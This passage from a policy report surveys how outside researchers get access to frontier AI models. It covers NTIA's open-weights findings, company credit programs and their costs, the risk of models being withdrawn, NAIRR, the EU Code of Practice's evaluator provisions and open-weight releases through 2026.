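NTIA agreed with much of this. It concluded that open weights let academics and nonprofits contribute more to AI research, and that some studies may need deeper access than closed models offer. It added that the net benefit might be limited because researchers also need computing power and training data. On audits, it went further, calling access to weights "necessary for most useful testing". That is hard to reconcile with Bucknall and Trager's finding that evaluation research usually needs little more than a model's outputs.

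NTIA mentioned sharing weights with vetted researchers only as an example and did not recommend that any company do so. It did want the government to keep the option of promoting structured access for researchers when a model might be risky but too little was known about it.

NTIA's recommendation to support external research was mainly about resources. It suggested grants and priority access to computing power through programs such as NAIRR, neither of which would give anyone access to a closed model. NTIA addressed that access most directly in a single sentence elsewhere in the report, where it wrote that the government should "aim to enable independent researcher access" to certain closed models. It reasoned that today's closed models show what open ones will be able to do later, so studying them would help the government prepare. It did not specify how deep the access should be, who should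 choose the researchers or what would happen if a company refused.

In answer to President Biden's question, NTIA found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It also warned that a ban would make it harder for researchers and regulators to gather the missing evidence.

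## Company access programs and open-weight releases up to December 2026

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program gives successful applicants up to $1,000 of credit on its ordinary API. The credit expires after a year and covers any model OpenAI offers to the public. The program page has no start date, and its only dated item is a note from 3 February 2025 that applications had reopened. Bucknall and Trager mentioned the program in 2023, so it already existed when OpenAI wrote to NTIA. R&D World listed it among OpenAI's current offers in summer 2026.

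According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must currently be affiliated with a university or other research organization, or represent a nonprofit that does research. They must also be based in a country where OpenAI supports its API. The company is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional backing. It reviews applications in March, June, September and December. Credits arrive four to six weeks after each review, so someone who applies in early April may wait until August. OpenAI makes the decisions itself, based on whether a proposal fits its priorities for the program and whether the applicant is genuine.

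The program page lists alignment, fairness, societal impact, misuse, robustness and interpretability among its subjects. Under interpretability, OpenAI asks how its models work "mechanistically" and what concepts they use. A grantee could look for clues in a model's answers, but the grant gives no access to activations. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application*, an undated page with the same credit limit, omits interpretability and robustness and adds subjects such as economic impacts and human-AI interaction. The grant doesn't raise rate limits (caps on API use in a given time), so grantees have to request an increase separately.

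### What $1,000 pays for

A team testing a model on 1,000 questions might ask each one ten times, because the answers vary. If each answer is 2,000 tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text by which providers bill), the team pays for 1,000 × 10 × 2,000, or 20 million, output tokens. If each prompt is 500 tokens long, it also pays for 5 million input tokens.

In November 2026 OpenAI launched two models. The company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as a cheaper one for everyday work. Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), from the price-tracking site ModelIndex. Sol costs $2 and $10, according to the site's *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026). OpenAI takes 40% off both models for eligible background requests if the customer accepts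 a wait of up to eight hours.

| Model and rate | Output | Prompts | Total | Complete runs from $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, standard | $800 | $40 | $840 | 1 |
| Astra, eight-hour wait | $480 | $24 | $504 | 1 |
| Sol, standard | $200 | $10 | $210 | 4 |
| Sol, eight-hour wait | $120 | $6 | $126 | 7 |

The grant covers this study but leaves little to spare on the stronger model. Testing five versions of every question to see whether wording affects the answers would cost $4,200 for Astra at the standard rate. Prices also change quickly. At the rates OpenAI listed in late September for the earlier GPT-6 Astra, the output alone would have used up the whole $1,000.

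### The programs at Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic offers free API credits for safety and alignment research through its External Researcher Access Program, but no access to nonpublic or experimental models. In an earlier, undated version of its instructions, Anthropic asked alignment researchers to email a short research plan and links to their work. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, also undated, describes a special program that had given researchers access to Claude "in select cases since 2022", before the model was on sale.

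Google's Gemini Academic Program offers API credits and higher rate limits to faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries. Google reviews applications monthly. It is particularly interested in benchmarks, scientific discovery and a few other areas, but accepts proposals from other disciplines. These terms appear in both an October 2025 copy of Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* and a 26 June 2026 copy at Tech Dev Notes (2026). Only the older copy includes fine-tuning and output probabilities among the functions Google suggests to researchers. Google may only have rewritten the page, since its documentation still had an entry on model tuning in June.

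Microsoft's program was the most generous of the four. In a call that opened on 24 August 2023, Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) offered up to $20,000 in credits for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Researchers could prompt GPT-4 and GPT-3 models and fine-tune the GPT-3 models. But they had less than three weeks to apply, and the credits expired on 31 January 2024. The program has since closed, according to an undated notice on Microsoft Research's *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Its successor, Microsoft Research's Agentic AI Research and Innovation initiative, focuses on AI agents and organizes work with academics around "Grand Challenges".

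| Program | Running by March 2024? | What it adds to an ordinary API account | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access Program | Yes, by 2023 | Up to $1,000 in credits | Listed as current in summer 2026 |
| Anthropic, External Researcher Access Program | A forerunner had run since 2022 | Credits | Researcher credits still on offer on 23 July 2026 |
| Google, Gemini Academic Program | Unclear | Credits and higher rate limits | Terms of 26 June 2026 |
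| Microsoft, Accelerating Foundation Models Research | Yes, from April 2023 | Up to $20,000 in credits (fall 2023) | Closed |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could therefore all have told NTIA about work with outside researchers. OpenAI and Microsoft filed comments that left it out.

### How many get in, and how far

The charge that companies admit few people remains hard to test, because none of the four appears to have published an acceptance rate. Microsoft comes closest to publishing one. Microsoft Research's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* reports close to 400 proposals from 170 universities in 33 countries for the fall 2023 call, and Microsoft's *AI ‘for all’* reports 200 projects in 15 countries. These figures don't give an acceptance rate, because the proposals came from a single call and the projects are a total for the grant program.

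The complaint that applicants might never hear back has some support. An old, undated form called *Researcher Access Program Application*, whose wording closely matches OpenAI's program page, warned of many requests and promised a reply only to people selected for a subsidy. OpenAI now promises to email every applicant after the review.

The companies' newest programs are much larger but have a different purpose. On 29 July 2026, Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* reported OpenAI's plan to give 100,000 researchers free use of its advanced models through 2027. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*, the program would start with 10,000 people at selected research-intensive universities, and applicants must describe their intended scientific use. Anthropic has opened 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to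 scientists and offers up to $50,000 in credits per project through its AI for Science program.

These programs help a physicist who wants to use a model as a tool more than they help someone who wants to study the model. A ChatGPT account is enough to try prompts by hand, but the 20-million-token experiment above needs an API, and OpenAI's offer covers ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex (now the name of its coding agent). Anthropic's $50,000 is 50 times OpenAI's grant for studying the models themselves.

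The critics are largely right about the depth of access. OpenAI's and Anthropic's research programs make ordinary access cheaper, and Google's also makes it faster, but none of the three offers weights, activations or gradients. Even Anthropic's fellows, whom it funds and mentors, "primarily use external infrastructure", by which Anthropic means open-source models and public APIs. Even so, Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows since early 2025 have published work from their fellowship.

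Research that uses only a model's outputs can also be good. Under Microsoft's program, Hannah Rose Kirk and Scott Hale of Oxford surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries about what they wanted from language models, then had them talk to several models and rate the answers. The work, which needed no access to the models' internals, won an award from the foundation behind NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

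Anthropic has gone beyond ordinary access once, in spring 2026, when it let three outside groups study how people use Claude: a Stanford laboratory, an Oxford laboratory and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote questions about roughly 250,000 conversations, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers saw only the categories and percentages (Anthropic, 2026). The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential tasks in more than half of the conversations.

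No paying customer can run such a study, so this is an exception to the pattern. However, it gives researchers access to records of use, not to the model's internals. The researchers could not read the conversations, so they had trouble catching badly worded questions. They first tested their questions on a public dataset, but some that worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and has not decided whether it can expand it.

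### Who decides, and what they can take back

The published terms leave selection to the companies. Google grants and removes access and credits "at Google's discretion". Microsoft Research's *How to apply* (2023) left the decision to Microsoft's "sole discretion", ruled out feedback to applicants and allowed only full-time faculty to be lead researchers. None of this shows that a company has turned down a critic, but an applicant who suspected it would have little evidence.

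Anthropic's pilot shows that a company can choose its researchers without controlling their results. The contract let Anthropic review the three groups' work only for user privacy, its own confidential information, accuracy and material that might help people break its rules. The groups may publish findings that are inconvenient for Anthropic. Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described ways around its safeguards, and it told the researchers which ones and why. These changes affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study.

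Joining an access program does not by itself give a researcher a safe harbor. OpenAI's usage policies still apply to its grantees, and a safety researcher whose account it suspends by mistake can appeal through the help center. The protection for academic safety research that OpenAI announced in 2024 is separate from its grants. On its Transparency Hub, a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists a disclosure policy for security flaws, paid bug bounties and an email address for reporting jailbreaks. These let researchers report findings, but a reporting channel alone does not protect their accounts during the research.

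Companies have also begun to give vetted users access to capabilities that they withhold from the general public. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for permission to do work that its safeguards would otherwise restrict, and OpenAI limits a life-sciences model to approved organizations. These programs resemble the structured access that Google described to NTIA, but they are meant to let specialists use a capability, and the company still decides who qualifies. Such access matters more as the public models' safeguards become stricter. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6.2's new safeguards may hamper some vulnerability research, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

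The risk of withdrawal also remains. After OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service, customers' existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires the base models. Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, compared with the three days that Codex users got. In November 2025 it also committed to preserving the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. This would allow Anthropic to give researchers access to a retired model again, but doesn't oblige it to do so.

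Researchers may still be able to use a withdrawn model through a second host. In August 2023, five months after OpenAI announced it was withdrawing Codex, Microsoft still listed it among the models it might provide. Governments can also cause a withdrawal. Techzine reported that Anthropic withdrew its model Fable 5 from the public in June 2026 after the US government ordered it to block unlicensed foreign users from certain models. Some organizations in a closed cybersecurity program kept access to a related model, Mythos Preview. Fable models later returned, but an outside researcher in the middle of an experiment with Fable 5 would have had to stop.

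### Access that relies less on goodwill

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which Google and Microsoft both supported in their comments to NTIA, gives companies less control over which researchers get access. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy back its pilot. Washington University told its researchers that the pilot reviews proposals monthly and makes 12-month awards. Companies still supply some of the resources it awards, and Microsoft committed $20 million in Azure credits, including access to AI models.

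A donor can also influence what researchers study. AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions* (2025) describes a track with up to $3.5 million in Microsoft credits for work on drug discovery, new materials and chip design, all of which apply AI to science or engineering. NAIRR also cannot make a developer give researchers access to a closed model's internals.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, goes further. In its safety and security chapter, developers of the most capable models promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to study systemic risks, the EU's term for large-scale harms from such models. The access covers the strongest version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the models' written reasoning where available. An evaluator could then tell whether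 a model that refuses a dangerous request is able to carry it out, which is difficult with the public version alone.

Signatories also promise to publish their criteria for choosing evaluators and not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who publish their findings. The evaluators must meet conditions such as following the developer's disclosure policy. This protection is close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but it covers a narrower group.

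The code is of limited use to academics seeking access. It covers systemic risks, so a linguist or a doctor studying other questions gains nothing from it. Developers still choose the evaluators and can provide the access through an API. They need not provide it for a model that counts as at least as safe as one already assessed. Signing is voluntary, though a company can use the code to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, and Meta refused.

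### What the companies did with their weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. The Apache 2.0 license allows almost any use, but OpenAI did not release the training data. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, a test similar to what it had told NTIA developers should do. It concluded that the fine-tuned model stayed below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. Researchers can now run path patching on a recent OpenAI model without the company's permission, though the results may not hold for GPT-6.2.

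Google followed its first Gemma models with Gemma 2 in June 2024 and Gemma 3 in March 2025, while keeping Gemini's weights closed. In 2024 it also published Gemma Scope, a set of tools that break Gemma 2's activations down into features that people can try to interpret. Such tools are expensive to build, so publishing them saved academics work as well as giving them access.

Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. It is unclear whether Meta has released the weights of any of its 2026 Muse models, and its general support for open weights is not evidence that it has.

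Meta expressed that support again by signing Microsoft's open letter of 24 July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed by 3 August, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signatories argue mainly on economic grounds, saying that open weights let universities and businesses build on advanced models without training their own, increase competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They also argue that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which is close to what Meta told NTIA in 2024.

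The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but say this does not justify prohibiting open weights. They ask the government to give researchers and startups more computing power and to avoid premature restrictions. They neither promise to release any particular model nor ask developers of closed models to give researchers access, so OpenAI and Google could sign without changing anything about GPT-6.2 or Gemini.

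Anthropic did not sign the letter. That alone doesn't show that it opposes open weights, since a company might have other reasons not to sign, such as the letter's defense of training models on the outputs of others. The closest thing to a stated position is a remark by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called open source a "red herring" in AI on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025. Amodei argued that a model's quality matters more than its openness, and that openness brings fewer benefits in AI than in ordinary software because people cannot read weights like source code. He was answering a question about commercial competition, and his answer doesn't settle whether Anthropic would ever share Claude's weights with researchers.
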